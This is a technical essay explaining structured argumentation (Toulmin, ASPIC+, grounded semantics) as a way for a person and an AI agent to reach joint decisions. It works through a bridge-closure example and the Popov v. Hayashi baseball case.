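# Structured argumentation as a shared language for decisions made by a person and an AI agent

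## What structured argumentation is and how it differs from a recommendation

Structured argumentation is a family of formal systems for reasoning with incomplete or contradictory information. Every argument has explicit premises, rules and a conclusion, so another party can object to one part without rejecting the rest. Philosophers, legal theorists and computer scientists developed these systems over several decades, but using one usually meant writing out the relevant knowledge by hand in formal notation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work, so several research groups have proposed that people and AI agents use structured argumentation to reach decisions together.

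Suppose an emergency officer and an AI agent must decide whether to close a bridge tonight. If the agent sends only the message "close the bridge", it is making an opaque recommendation, meaning advice without reasons that the recipient can inspect and change. The officer can follow or ignore the advice, but she has no place to add information that the agent lacks.

The agent could instead send an argument: tonight's forecast is beyond the bridge's safety limit; when the forecast is beyond the limit, the officer should normally close the bridge; so she should close it tonight. She might doubt the forecast because she has heard that the instrument behind it is faulty. Or she might accept the forecast but still have a reason to keep the bridge open, such as ambulances needing it. The agent would need to reply differently to each objection.

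### The parts of an argument

An argument is a conclusion together with the premises and rules that lead to it. For example, the premise that today is Sunday and the rule that the shop normally shuts on Sundays lead to the conclusion that the shop is shut. A premise is a statement from which the argument starts. It can be a fact or an assumption, which the parties take as true until they have reason to doubt it, as a traveller assumes that the train will run on time.

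The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its premises. For example, if Anna is Ben's mother, then Anna is older than Ben. A defeasible rule normally holds but has exceptions, like the rule about the shop, which fails on the Sunday before Christmas. Most rules people use in practical decisions are defeasible, including the one about the bridge.

To rebut an argument is to argue for the opposite of its conclusion, or of a step within it. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), the philosopher John Pollock gives an example in which Jones reports that it is raining and Smith reports that it is not. To undercut an argument is to show that one of its defeasible rules does not apply in this case. Pollock's example is an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp removes the reason for believing that the object is red, but it is no reason to believe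 that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light.

The officer's remark about the faulty instrument works like the lamp. It undercuts the argument for closing the bridge but doesn't support the claim that the bridge is safe. An agent that listed her remark under "reasons to keep the bridge open" would have misunderstood her, and a plain list of pros and cons makes that mistake easy.

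*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that prints formal rules as English sentences, using "necessarily" for strict rules and "normally" for defeasible ones. Its main example is a lawsuit over who owns a baseball. One rule is that if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he had it. Another is that his testimony does not stand on its own because it is inconsistent. The second rule undercuts the first, so whether Popov ever controlled the ball stays open unless another argument settles it.

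A solver is a deterministic program that builds and evaluates the arguments, then labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. If Smith and Jones are equally reliable, a cautious solver labels "it is raining" undecided. If Smith turns out to have been in another town, that fact undercuts his report, and the label changes to accepted. A successful attack is called a defeat, but not every attack succeeds, because some rules are stronger than others.

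### Where the systems come from

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published *The Uses of Argument*, which attacked the idea that every serious argument can take the form of a proof. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out the scheme he offered instead. In one example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject. The datum supporting it is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Statutes provide the backing for the warrant. The qualifier "presumably" marks the claim as less than certain, and a rebuttal names an exception, such as that Harry's parents were aliens. Toulmin's warrant is a defeasible rule. His "rebuttal" is broader than the modern term because, by his own description, it covers circumstances that set the warrant aside (undercutting) as well as circumstances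 that defeat the conclusion (rebutting).

Pollock separated the two kinds of defeater in work he dates to 1970 and 1974, and held that no others exist. He also wanted a machine that could reason this way. He argued that any agent in a complicated world must draw conclusions from imperfect sensors and partial evidence, and must therefore be ready to withdraw them. His program, OSCAR, collected arguments into a graph and computed which remained undefeated.

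Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation frameworks, introduced in 1995, leave out the content of arguments and represent only the attacks between them. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a patient who has high blood pressure. One argument favours diuretics and another favours beta blockers. The two attack each other, because giving one treatment rules out the other. A third argument, that the patient has emphysema and so should not take beta blockers, attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third argument, so it is accepted and the argument for beta blockers is rejected. The argument for diuretics is then accepted, because its only attacker has been rejected. This calculation requires no medical knowledge because it uses only the attacks, but for the same reason the framework doesn't show a doctor what an attack means or which premise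 to check.

Structured systems put the contents back while keeping Dung's way of evaluating the attacks, or something close to it. Four of them are prominent:

- ASPIC+ represents an argument as a tree that chains strict and defeasible rules from the premises up to the conclusion.
- Assumption-based argumentation also uses a tree, but it puts all the uncertainty into the assumptions at the leaves, and every attack targets one of those.
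- Defeasible logic programming derives its arguments from the rules of a logic program, some of which admit exceptions.
- Deductive argumentation represents an argument as a pair, a set of formulas and a claim that follows from them logically.

The choice of framework affects what a party may attack. ABDA-NL, for instance, uses ASPIC-, a variant of ASPIC+. Unlike ASPIC+, ASPIC- lets a user rebut any step of an argument, even one that follows from a strict rule.

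### What a structured argument is easy to confuse with

An argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against a claim. Tools for drawing and editing them have existed for decades, and *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most developed. A language model extracts Toulmin's six elements from a set of documents, and the user edits the graph with the model's help. The system recounts the support for a claim after each edit. It has no fixed procedure for deciding which claims stand; instead, the language model writes a new judgment from the edited graph.

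In one demonstration of GroundWork, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the system returns sixteen pieces of support and four of opposition. Twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and the one clinical trial in the collection failed. All twelve bear on patients only through a rule that none of the documents states, roughly that what works in mice works in people, so the count makes the case look stronger than it is. GroundWork marks this rule as inferred, but the researcher has to go through the mouse results and question them herself. In a structured argument, each of the twelve would rest on that defeasible rule, and showing that the rule does not apply to this drug would stop all of them from counting as support.

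A feature-importance explanation, such as one produced by the popular methods LIME and SHAP, lists the inputs that counted most towards a model's output. Berman argues in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* that such a list falls short of an argument. His example is a model that predicts from people's taste in music whether they are introverted. Suppose LIME identifies danceability as the decisive feature, and Sam's liking for danceable music is 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Toulmin's terms, this is a datum, but the warrant is missing. The model may have learned that introverts fall below some threshold, or it may combine danceability with loudness in a way nobody could put into words, and neither LIME nor SHAP can show which. Berman concludes that black-box models, among which he counts deep neural networks and random forests, cannot give reasons in the argumentative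 sense.

Some simpler models can. A linear model computes its prediction as

ŷ = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ

where each X is a feature measured against the average person and each β is the weight that the model has learned for that feature. Berman reads a positive ŷ as the claim that the person is extraverted and a negative one as the claim that the person is introverted. A feature supports the claim when its product βᵢXᵢ has the same sign as ŷ, and the size of the product gives the force of the reason. The sign of the weight supplies the warrant. Berman built a small game around this, in which a chatbot calls somebody introverted and the player asks why. The chatbot answers that the person likes high-energy music. If the player is still puzzled, it adds that, statistically, people who like such music are more likely to be introverted.

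The method is attractive because the warrant comes from the weights that produced the prediction. The warrant is a little less faithful than it sounds, because a regression weight describes the effect of one feature while the others stay constant, and the chatbot's sentence omits that condition. Berman himself raises a different objection, which is that people leave warrants out all the time. Somebody who says "it's cold in here, so let's close the window" doesn't need to explain the connection. He replies that a listener can fill the gap only when the speaker reasons in a familiar way, which we can't assume of a machine. I see no weakness in that reply, but it concerns only what people would need to judge a claim.

 

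Berman knew of no data that settled whether they would then judge it better. Earlier studies he cites found that explanations made people rely too much on AI or left their accuracy unchanged, but none had tested an argumentative system.

LIME and SHAP belong to a wider class of explanations that are produced only after the decision. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) object that such methods account for single outputs without implying that the output is correct. They point out that people cannot inspect a colleague's neurons and instead ask one another for reasoning that others can check, and they want the same standard for machines. Deleting part of an explanation shows which kind it is. If the officer removes the forecast from a structured argument, the solver recomputes the labels and "close the bridge" may lose its support, whereas crossing out a sentence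 in an after-the-fact explanation leaves the recommendation unchanged. Passing this check does not make an argument true, since flawless reasoning from a wrong forecast can still lead to an unnecessary closure.

A language model's chain of thought, the steps it writes on the way to an answer, looks most like a structured argument. It has premises, intermediate conclusions and a result, all in readable prose. But it can omit factors that influenced the answer, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. Also, no procedure outside the model determines what follows from each step. If the officer corrects the third step, the model writes a new text, which may or may not carry the correction through to the result.

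### Four conditions for a shared language

Mirsky and colleagues ask that users be able to identify assumptions, challenge premises and see how a challenge changes the conclusion. This covers most of what a shared language requires, but only from the user's side. A notation that serves both the person and the agent has to meet four conditions, and any evidence about structured argumentation between them should be judged against these conditions.

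1. Both parties can read it. An officer with no training in logic must be able to find the premise that she disagrees with, in the time that she has.
2. Both parties can write in it. This does not require equal authority. In GroundWork the model can only propose changes to the argument, and a person must accept each one before it counts. But a person who can only approve or reject has no way to add the fact that the agent lacks.
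3. Both parties give it the same meaning. If the officer means "closed to private cars" and the agent's rules treat "closed" as closed to ambulances too, they can agree on every line and still be planning different nights.
4. What they write changes the result. A new premise or exception has to enter the calculation, and not merely the record of the conversation.

Berman's game meets the first condition because the player can ask for the warrant and disbelieve it. It fails the fourth because none of the moves Berman describes changes a weight in the model. Raw formal notation has the opposite problem, since every symbol affects the result but few officers could read it.

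The third condition is the hardest to check, because nothing signals a failure. Vink and colleagues found one when they walked four professionals through GroundWork in sessions of about an hour. An immunologist recognised all of Toulmin's elements in papers from their own field. A business executive took "backing" to mean "my knowledge base", the things they already knew, whereas Toulmin used it to mean the support for a particular warrant. Four people are too few to show how common such misreadings are, but the example shows that they can occur even when a diagram is tidy and clearly labelled.

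### Reasoning with people rather than for them

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the idea in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, a position paper for a conference on autonomous agents. They propose agents that reason with people rather than for them, using an architecture with three components. A language model generates candidate arguments and the relations between them, while a separate solver determines which arguments are acceptable. Every argument links to the passages it came from, so a reader can catch an invented claim. When a user changes a strength, adds an attack or introduces a premise, the solver recomputes the labels across the whole graph.

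This avoids Berman's question of whether anyone can extract honest reasons from a model that has already made its prediction. Vasileiou and colleagues take the decision away from the model, so its inner workings matter less. The model suggests arguments, and the conclusion depends on the arguments that have been put forward. They contrast this with ordinary explainable AI, where even an interactive explanation that lets the user try out "what if" questions treats the model's reasoning as fixed. Here, the user edits the reasoning itself. They see a similar approach in Evaluative AI, a proposal to give people evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation.

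The main example is a prescription. The first argument is that the patient's symptoms match a certain condition, and the second is that drug X treats that condition effectively, so the system concludes that the doctor should prescribe X. A physician adds a third argument, that the patient has a contraindication, and has it attack the second. The solver propagates the change, and the system may then advise against X. The example illustrates the fourth condition, but it is less precise than it could be. The contraindication makes this patient an exception to the rule that one prescribes an effective drug, so it undercuts that rule and leaves the claim that X is effective intact. The distinction could matter if someone then asks whether X would suit a different patient.

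In the division of labour they envisage, the agent assembles large amounts of evidence into a revisable structure and finds alternatives that people overlook, while the person sets the goals and judges the risk. To get there from current prototypes, they write, agents will have to refine arguments over many turns and respect the norms of particular professions, such as legal standards of proof.

The weak point is the first component. A solver guarantees that the labels follow from the graph it receives, but Mirsky, Vasileiou and colleagues note that the formal guarantees depend on how accurate and complete the extracted arguments are. If the language model never proposes the argument about ambulances and the officer does not think of it, the solver will accept "close the bridge".

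Vasileiou and colleagues report no experiment. They acknowledge that nobody has measured whether joint decisions contain fewer errors than those of a person or an AI alone, whether people can easily find and correct mistakes, or whether the system raises or lowers mental effort. They also ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system. A delay could be reason enough for an officer who must decide tonight not to use it.

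## Writing the scenario down as facts, assumptions and rules

A solver builds its arguments only from the knowledge base, which is the scenario written down as facts, assumptions, rules and rule strengths. Most of the judgement in structured argumentation goes into writing the knowledge base, because the solver's part afterwards is mechanical.

### Building the bridge knowledge base

The officer and the agent begin by writing the decision as one statement that the solver can accept or reject. They choose `close_bridge`, which stands for "the officer should close the bridge to all traffic tonight, ambulances included". They write keeping the bridge open as its negation, `-close_bridge`, so that the solver will treat the two as conflicting.

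Next they list the facts. The river gauge reads 4.2 m, above the alert level of 4.0 m, the gauge missed its last service, and the bridge is the only ambulance route.

They then check whether any of these is really an assumption. In the notation of Bowers and colleagues, a fact is a strict rule without premises and an assumption is a defeasible rule without premises, so a good enough counterargument can defeat an assumption but not a fact. Both parties can look at the gauge and agree on what it reads, but "the river stands at 4.2 m" also depends on the gauge working. If the agent entered that as a fact, the missed service could not count against that claim. Neither the officer nor the agent expects to withdraw any of the three statements before morning, so all three stay as facts and the knowledge base starts with no assumptions.

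Next they write the rules. A high reading means a flood tonight (r1), a flood tonight is a reason to close the bridge (r2), and being the only ambulance route is a reason not to close it (r3). They must mark each rule as strict or defeasible. Modgil and Prakken's tutorial, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, uses strict rules for definitions, such as the rule that bachelors are not married. One way to test whether a rule is strict is to turn it round. If no bachelor is married, then no married person is a bachelor. But although men usually have no beard, it doesn't follow that people with beards are usually not men. Turning r2 round gives "if the officer should keep the bridge open, the river will not flood", which doesn't follow either. So r2 is defeasible, and so are the others.

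Next, they write down the known exceptions. The missed service is a reason to doubt the gauge's reading, so they add r4, which undercuts r1: if the gauge missed its last service, r1 does not apply.

Strengths matter only where two arguments rebut each other, as those built with r2 and r3 do. An undercutter succeeds whatever the strengths, so r4 doesn't need to outrank r1. Modgil and Prakken let the user decide where strengths come from, and mention the reliability of a sensor or witness, statistical probability, the age of a rule and legal precedence. None of these helps much with r2 and r3. Ranking the danger of a flooded bridge against that of a delayed ambulance is a value judgement that the officer should make. Until she does, the two rules have equal strength.

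A glossary pairs every symbol with a plain sentence. The symbol ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, → would mark a strict one, and a minus sign means "not".

| Entry | Plain sentence |
|---|---|
| Fact: `high_reading` | The river gauge reads 4.2 m, above the alert level of 4.0 m. |
| Fact: `missed_service` | The gauge missed its last service. |
| Fact: `only_route` | The bridge is the only ambulance route. |
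| r1: `high_reading ⇒ flood_tonight` | If the gauge reads above the alert level, then normally the river floods tonight. |
| r2: `flood_tonight ⇒ close_bridge` | If the river floods tonight, then normally the officer should close the bridge. |
| r3: `only_route ⇒ -close_bridge` | If the bridge is the only ambulance route, then normally the officer should not close it. |
| r4: `missed_service ⇒ -r1` | If the gauge missed its last service, then normally r1 does not apply. |

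### A court case in the same format

ABDA-NL's main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over a baseball hit into the stands. Popov stopped the ball with his glove, but a mob attacked him and he lost it. Hayashi, who had not attacked anyone, picked it up. Judge McCarthy ruled that the two men should share the ball's value equally. In 2012 Prakken, who also co-wrote the ASPIC+ tutorial, published a formal reconstruction of the judge's reasoning, and Bowers and colleagues based their version on it. Their version has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, which yield 77 arguments and 24 attacks.

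The number of arguments equals the number of entries, since 19, 20 and 38 add up to 77. Each fact and assumption counts as one argument, and a rule adds one argument for each way the solver can derive its premises. On this count the bridge has seven arguments, from three facts and four rules. The totals match partly by luck, because a rule can add no arguments or several.

Bowers and colleagues print four of the rules as samples:

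```
popov_qual_right ⇒ -hayashi_no_return             [rp]
hayashi_legit_claim ⇒ hayashi_no_return           [rh]
popov_testimony_control ⇒ popov_had_full_control  [wt1]
cs3_valid, testimony_inconsistent ⇒ -wt1          [cs3]
```

Hayashi must normally return the ball if Popov has a qualified right to it (rp), but he normally need not return it if he has a legitimate claim himself (rh). These conclusions are opposites, so the two rules conflict in the same way as r2 and r3. In the other pair, the exception for inconsistent testimony (cs3) undercuts the rule about Popov's testimony (wt1), just as r4 undercuts r1.

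The premise `cs3_valid` has no counterpart in the bridge example. It is the assumption that cs3 rests on a good principle, that inconsistent testimony is unreliable. Bowers and colleagues include an assumption of this kind for each commonsense or legal principle in the case, which partly explains why the model has twenty assumptions. They follow Prakken, who separates whether a rule is valid from whether it applies to a particular case. Somebody who invokes r4 still believes that high readings normally mean floods, but not when they come from this gauge. If they thought the alert level was out of date, they would be challenging the validity of r1, and the bridge knowledge base would need another assumption, "r1 is valid", to represent what they were challenging.

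In Prakken's reconstruction, the validity assumptions decide the case. McCarthy considered settling it by rp or rh but rejected both, because each would have given everything to one of two people with legitimate claims. Prakken represents this rejection as an attack on the assumptions that rp and rh are valid. The other arguments for giving the whole ball to one man also fail, because each depends on a rule that is invalid or does not apply, so Prakken never has to rank one rule above another. This is a good reason to write exceptions before strengths, because the officer may be able to avoid the hard choice between r2 and r3 by finding out whether the gauge works.

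The same case can be written down as different knowledge bases. Prakken's version of rp also requires that Hayashi holds the ball and that Popov demands it back. The sample from Bowers and colleagues omits these conditions. This is harmless here because nobody disputed either, but under the shorter rule Hayashi would have to return the ball even if he had already sold it. Other differences are larger. An earlier model of the case by Wyner and colleagues resolves conflicts by ranking values, including public order, which Prakken left out because he found little basis for it in what the judge wrote.

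### Using argumentation schemes to find what is missing

The easiest entries to miss are those everybody takes for granted. Prakken's model contains ten commonsense rules, several of which he had to supply because the judge left them unstated. One of them is that a person who loses hold of something during a violent attack loses it involuntarily. No lawyer would bother to state this, but the solver cannot complete the argument without it.

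Argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, help with this. The philosopher Douglas Walton, later with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, catalogued dozens of them, including arguments from witness testimony and from sunk costs. Each scheme comes with critical questions that a doubter could ask. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that someone is an expert in a field and asserts a claim within it, and the conclusion is that the claim is presumably true. Its six critical questions are about the expert, the assertion and the evidence.

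Modgil and Prakken treat a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. A question may cast doubt on a premise or reveal an exception, which becomes an undercutter. Prakken treats the videotape of the baseball incident this way, using the rule that what a recording shows is normally true unless the recording is unreliable. A gauge fits the same pattern, and Walton's questions about experts need little change to work for an instrument.

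| Question about an expert | The same question about the gauge | What a bad answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the expert? | How accurate is this type of gauge? | An exception to r1 |
| Is the claim within the expert's field? | Does the gauge measure the river at the bridge, or far upstream? | An exception to r1 |
| What did the expert say that implies the claim? | Does 4.2 m now imply a flood tonight? | A missing step between reading and flood |
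| Is the expert personally reliable? | Is this particular gauge in working order? | r4 |
| Do other experts agree? | Do other gauges on the river agree? | An argument that there will be no flood |
| Does the expert have evidence? | Is 4.2 m a fresh measurement, or has the display frozen? | An exception to r1 |

The third question shows that r1 combines two steps, one from the gauge reading to the height of the river and one from the height of the river to a flood. The missed service casts doubt only on the first step. If the officer walked down to the bridge and saw that the water was high, the state of the gauge would no longer matter, but she would need a new rule to get from what she saw to a flood. Prakken found similar shortcuts in the baseball case. One professor held that a fan does not possess a ball knocked loose by incidental contact, and Prakken needed several rules to spell out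 why. Splitting every such rule would make a knowledge base very long, so it makes sense to split only the rules where somebody is likely to attack an intermediate step.

To answer a critical question, someone has to know the relevant facts, such as that the gauge missed its service. That claim rests on a maintenance log, which is open to the same kinds of questions. An officer who must decide tonight can reasonably stop at the questions that nobody could answer in time.

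### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Suppose the agent marks r2 as strict, so that a flood always means closing the bridge. A strict rule should also hold in reverse. Here that means that if the officer should not close the bridge, there will be no flood. Modgil and Prakken advise adding this reversed version explicitly, because without it the solver can accept two contradictory conclusions. But r3 already leads from the ambulance route to not closing the bridge, so the solver will construct an argument that the river will not flood because ambulances need the bridge. Wishful thinking like this, where a conclusion about the world follows from what somebody ought to do, usually means that somebody has marked a default as strict.

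A value judgement entered as a fact is harder to see because it causes no absurdity. If the agent enters "the ambulance route matters more than the flood risk" as a fact, the officer may disagree, but she has no way to argue against it. For example, ABDA-NL lets users suspend any assumption or defeasible rule, but not a fact. When two people agree on everything they can observe and still dispute a "fact", it probably belongs among the assumptions or the strengths. Prakken's treatment of fairness is a good model. He writes that a rule is not valid in this kind of case if it fails to promote fairness, and that a rule fails to promote fairness if it ignores one party's interests. A critic can attack either step, which would not be possible if he had entered "an equal split is fair" as a fact.

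Leaving out an exception produces a different symptom. Without r4, every fact about the bridge is true and every rule is sensible, but the solver accepts that the river will flood based on a reading from a gauge that nobody has serviced. An officer who knows about the gauge will reject the conclusion but won't find a false line. She should then look for a rule that doesn't hold tonight instead of rereading the premises.

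The last mistake is to use two symbols for one proposition. If the agent writes the conclusion of r3 as `keep_open` instead of `-close_bridge`, then on a night when the gauge is in order the solver will accept both `close_bridge` and `keep_open`, since no entry makes them incompatible. That error is at least visible in the output. It is worse if the agent enters the missed service as `gauge_not_serviced` while r4 requires `missed_service`, because r4 then has no effect, as if it had been left out. The glossary is the easiest protection, because two symbols with nearly the same sentence stand out when somebody reads down the list.

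The glossary does not show conflicts between statements that are worded differently. "Hayashi must return the ball" and "the two men must share its value" can't both be the outcome, but neither is the negation of the other, so Prakken had to declare the conflict separately.

### The cost of writing it all by hand

Seven entries are enough for a textbook bridge, but a real domain can need hundreds, and the difficulty of producing them has held the field back before. Expert systems, the rule-based programs that dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s, had many of the qualities people now want from structured argumentation, including explicit knowledge and reasoning that a user could inspect and question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes their limits to the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck". Experts often could not put into words the knowledge behind their judgements.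 Even when they could, turning it into formal rules took long collaboration with specialists called knowledge engineers.

Better software can reduce part of this work. In *Implementing ANGELIC Designs Using Logiak* (2019), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a system they built with the law firm Weightmans to advise whether employers should contest claims for hearing loss caused by noise at work. With guidance from a legal expert, they drew the considerations from statutes, cases, commentaries and training materials and arranged them in a tree. Under one node, the employer breached its duty unless it told staff of the risks, had ways to reduce the noise, marked protection zones, monitored health and assessed the risks. Translating the design into Prolog, a logic programming language, was fairly mechanical but took "considerable effort", and they also had to build an interface from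 scratch.

They then rebuilt the system in Logiak, a tool that needs no programming, and found that this mostly meant copying the design across. The new version gave fully correct results on the old test data. Rebuilding a second design, for disputes over trade secrets, raised 15 mostly minor queries, and resolving them improved the design. Atkinson and colleagues give no hours for either method, so it is unclear how much time Logiak saved. Somebody also still had to do the hardest part first, which was reading the cases and questioning the expert.

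Another way to reduce the work is to write the rules once and reuse them. *Argumentation benchmarks from the wild* describes a Dutch police system that advises people whether to report a suspected online fraud. A fixed set of defeasible rules defines the offence, and each citizen supplies only the evidence. An emergency service could do the same for the bridge. The four rules would be much the same on every wet night, so the officer would need to enter only the reading, the service record and the state of the other roads. This works best where cases are similar, because a rule set written for ordinary floods may lack the exception that matters in an unusual one.

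Others try to collect the content with less effort. The survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) lists automatic extraction of arguments from documents, hand coding by researchers, and "argument harvesting", in which a chatbot with little or no knowledge of the subject gets arguments and counterarguments from its users.

Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, thinks that the bottleneck has lasted fifty years because knowledge engineers misunderstood the task. He argues that people work out much of what they think only when they have to defend it, whereas knowledge engineers assumed that experts already had finished rules in mind. In his system, a language model looks for combinations of the expert's claims and denials that seem to conflict. The expert can withdraw a claim, reword it, or reply that there is no conflict. Only conflicts that the expert accepts enter the knowledge base.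 In the bridge example, the agent might suggest that the officer cannot both trust tonight's reading and believe that the gauge is overdue for service. If she agrees, she has more or less stated r4 without being asked to list exceptions.

This seems a more natural way to question an officer than handing her a blank form, but there is little evidence for it. Allen reports a single session, about a published standard for recording where data comes from, and finds that the conflicts it raised match design decisions documented elsewhere. A language model's training data could have included material about that standard, but not about the habits of one town's emergency service. He also recognises that a false alarm wastes one turn of the conversation, while a conflict that the model misses may never come up.

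Language models can also write the rules. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model turns a plain description into answer set programming, a related rule language that allows exceptions, and revises its rules after seeing what the solver returns, without any hand-written domain knowledge. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent an empty file and a set of worked examples, and the agent must write rules from which the solver derives the right answer to each example. The officer can't check rules this way because nobody has a record of whether closing the bridge was right on past nights, so somebody who knows the river would still have to read the rules.

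## Working out which conclusions stand

Once the officer and the agent have agreed on a knowledge base, neither can choose which conclusions follow from it. In the bridge example, the officer could do the calculation on paper in a few minutes and get the same labels as the solver.

### Chaining rules into arguments

Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, defines arguments step by step, so that larger ones contain smaller ones. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be arguments with the conclusions p₁, …, pₙ. If the knowledge base contains the rule p₁, …, pₙ ⇒ c, then

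A = (A₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ c)

is also an argument, and its conclusion, Conc(A), is c. Strict rules work the same way, with → in place of ⇒. The process can start because facts and assumptions are rules without premises (n = 0), so they need no earlier arguments.

Suppose that nobody has looked at the maintenance log yet, so the missed service is not in the knowledge base. The solver can then build five arguments:

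- A1: `high_reading`, a fact
- A2: A1 ⇒ `flood_tonight`, using r1
- A3: A2 ⇒ `close_bridge`, using r2
- B1: `only_route`, a fact
- B2: B1 ⇒ `-close_bridge`, using r3

Rule r4 adds nothing because its premise is missing.

The solver records the sub-arguments and defeasible rules of each argument. Sub(A) contains A and all its sub-arguments, so Sub(A3) = {A1, A2, A3}. DefRules(A) contains all the defeasible rules in A, and LastDefRules(A) contains only the last ones. For A3, these sets are {r1, r2} and {r2}. If an argument ends with a strict rule, the solver finds the last defeasible rules by going back through the strict steps to the nearest one or more defeasible rules.

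### From attacks to defeats

Write −p for the opposite of p, and n(r) for the statement that the defeasible rule r applies. In the bridge knowledge base, `-r1` is the opposite of n(r1). There are two kinds of attack:

- A rebuts B on B′ if B′ is a sub-argument of B and Conc(A) = −Conc(B′).
- A undercuts B on B′ if B′ is a sub-argument of B whose last step uses the defeasible rule r, and Conc(A) = −n(r).

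A rebuttal also requires B′ to contain a defeasible rule, since nothing can overturn a conclusion that follows strictly from facts. ASPIC+ has a third kind of attack, undermining, which targets an uncertain premise. Undermining is unnecessary in ASPIC-, because there an attack on an assumption is an ordinary rebuttal.

An attack on a sub-argument is also an attack on every argument built on it. For example, undercutting the step from the gauge reading to a flood (A2) also undercuts the argument for closing the bridge (A3).

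The arguments' strengths then determine which attacks succeed. A defeats B if A undercuts B, or if A rebuts B on B′ and A is not weaker than B′. If two equally strong arguments rebut each other, each defeats the other.

The solver compares the attacking argument only with B′, the part of B under attack. If a second gauge gave a reason to expect no flood, the solver would compare that reason only with A2. How strongly the officer felt about closing bridges during floods would make no difference. According to *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, systems that record which argument attacks which, but not which part is attacked, can accept inconsistent conclusions.

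### Labelling the arguments

Grounded semantics, the cautious method that ABDA-NL uses, labels the arguments as follows:

1. Accept every argument that has no defeater, or whose defeaters are all rejected.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until no label changes.
4. Label all remaining arguments undecided.

The procedure always finishes because it never withdraws a label and the number of arguments is finite. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. A conclusion is accepted if at least one argument for it is accepted. It is undecided if none is accepted but at least one is undecided, and otherwise it is rejected.

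The table gives the results for the bridge in three states. In state (a), all rules are equally strong and the service record is missing. In state (b), the officer has ranked r3, the rule about ambulances, below the other rules. State (c) keeps that ranking and adds the service record, which produces two more arguments, C1 for `missed_service` and C2 for `-r1`.

| Argument | Conclusion | State (a) | State (b) | State (c) |
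|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | `high_reading` | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| A2 | `flood_tonight` | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| A3 | `close_bridge` | undecided | accepted | rejected |
| B1 | `only_route` | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| B2 | `-close_bridge` | undecided | rejected | accepted |
| C1 | `missed_service` | absent | absent | accepted |
| C2 | `-r1` | absent | absent | accepted |
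| Defeats | | A3 defeats B2; B2 defeats A3 | A3 defeats B2 | A3 defeats B2; C2 defeats A2; C2 defeats A3 |

In state (a), the solver accepts both facts and the flood argument in the first pass because nothing defeats them. It can't accept A3 or B2 because each has a defeater that the solver hasn't rejected. The solver therefore concludes that a flood is expected but leaves the question about the bridge undecided.

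The officer can provide one by ranking the rules, as in state (b). B2 still attacks A3, but the attack now fails because B2 is the weaker argument. Only one defeat remains, and the solver accepts closing the bridge.

The service record reverses this result. In the first pass over state (c), the solver accepts C2, which nothing defeats, and rejects A2 and A3. In the second pass it accepts B2, because B2's only defeater, A3, has been rejected. The ambulance rule determines the outcome even though it is the weakest in the knowledge base, because every argument that could defeat it has been rejected. The officer's ranking no longer affects the result. If all the rules were equally strong, B2 would also defeat A3, making four defeats, but every label would stay the same.

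In state (c), "Flood tonight: rejected" means only that every argument for a flood has failed. The river could still overflow. If the officer thinks that a bridge with no working gauge is itself a hazard, she has to add that as another rule, because the solver won't add it automatically.

### How to compare two arguments

State (b) was simple because r3 was weaker than both rules in the argument for closing. Suppose instead that the officer puts r1 at level 1, r3 at level 2 and r2 at level 3, where a higher level means a stronger rule. She doubts how well the gauge predicts floods, but considers a flood a stronger reason to close the bridge than the ambulance route is to keep it open. The service record is again missing. The argument for closing now contains one rule weaker than r3 and one stronger, so the result depends on how the solver compares arguments.

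It needs to know which rules to look at. Last-link comparison looks only at the last defeasible rules of each argument, and weakest-link comparison looks at all of them. If this leaves more than one rule on either side, the solver also needs a way to compare sets of rules:

- In the elitist ordering, a set S is weaker than a set T if some rule in S is weaker than every rule in T.
- In the democratic ordering, S is weaker than T if every rule in S is weaker than some rule in T.

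When every rule has a level, the elitist ordering compares the weakest rule of each set and the democratic ordering compares the strongest.

| Method | Deciding rule for closing | Deciding rule against closing | Accepted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-link | r2, level 3 | r3, level 2 | `close_bridge` |
| Weakest-link, elitist | r1, level 1 | r3, level 2 | `-close_bridge` |
| Weakest-link, democratic | r2, level 3 | r3, level 2 | `close_bridge` |

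Each row follows from the definitions. Last-link compares {r2} with {r3}, and r3 is weaker, so only A3's attack succeeds. Weakest-link compares {r1, r2} with {r3}. Under the elitist version, A3 is the weaker argument because r1 is weaker than r3, so B2 defeats it. The democratic version would count {r1, r2} as weaker only if both r1 and r2 were weaker than r3, and r2 isn't. It counts {r3} as weaker instead, because r3 is weaker than r2, so the bridge closes.

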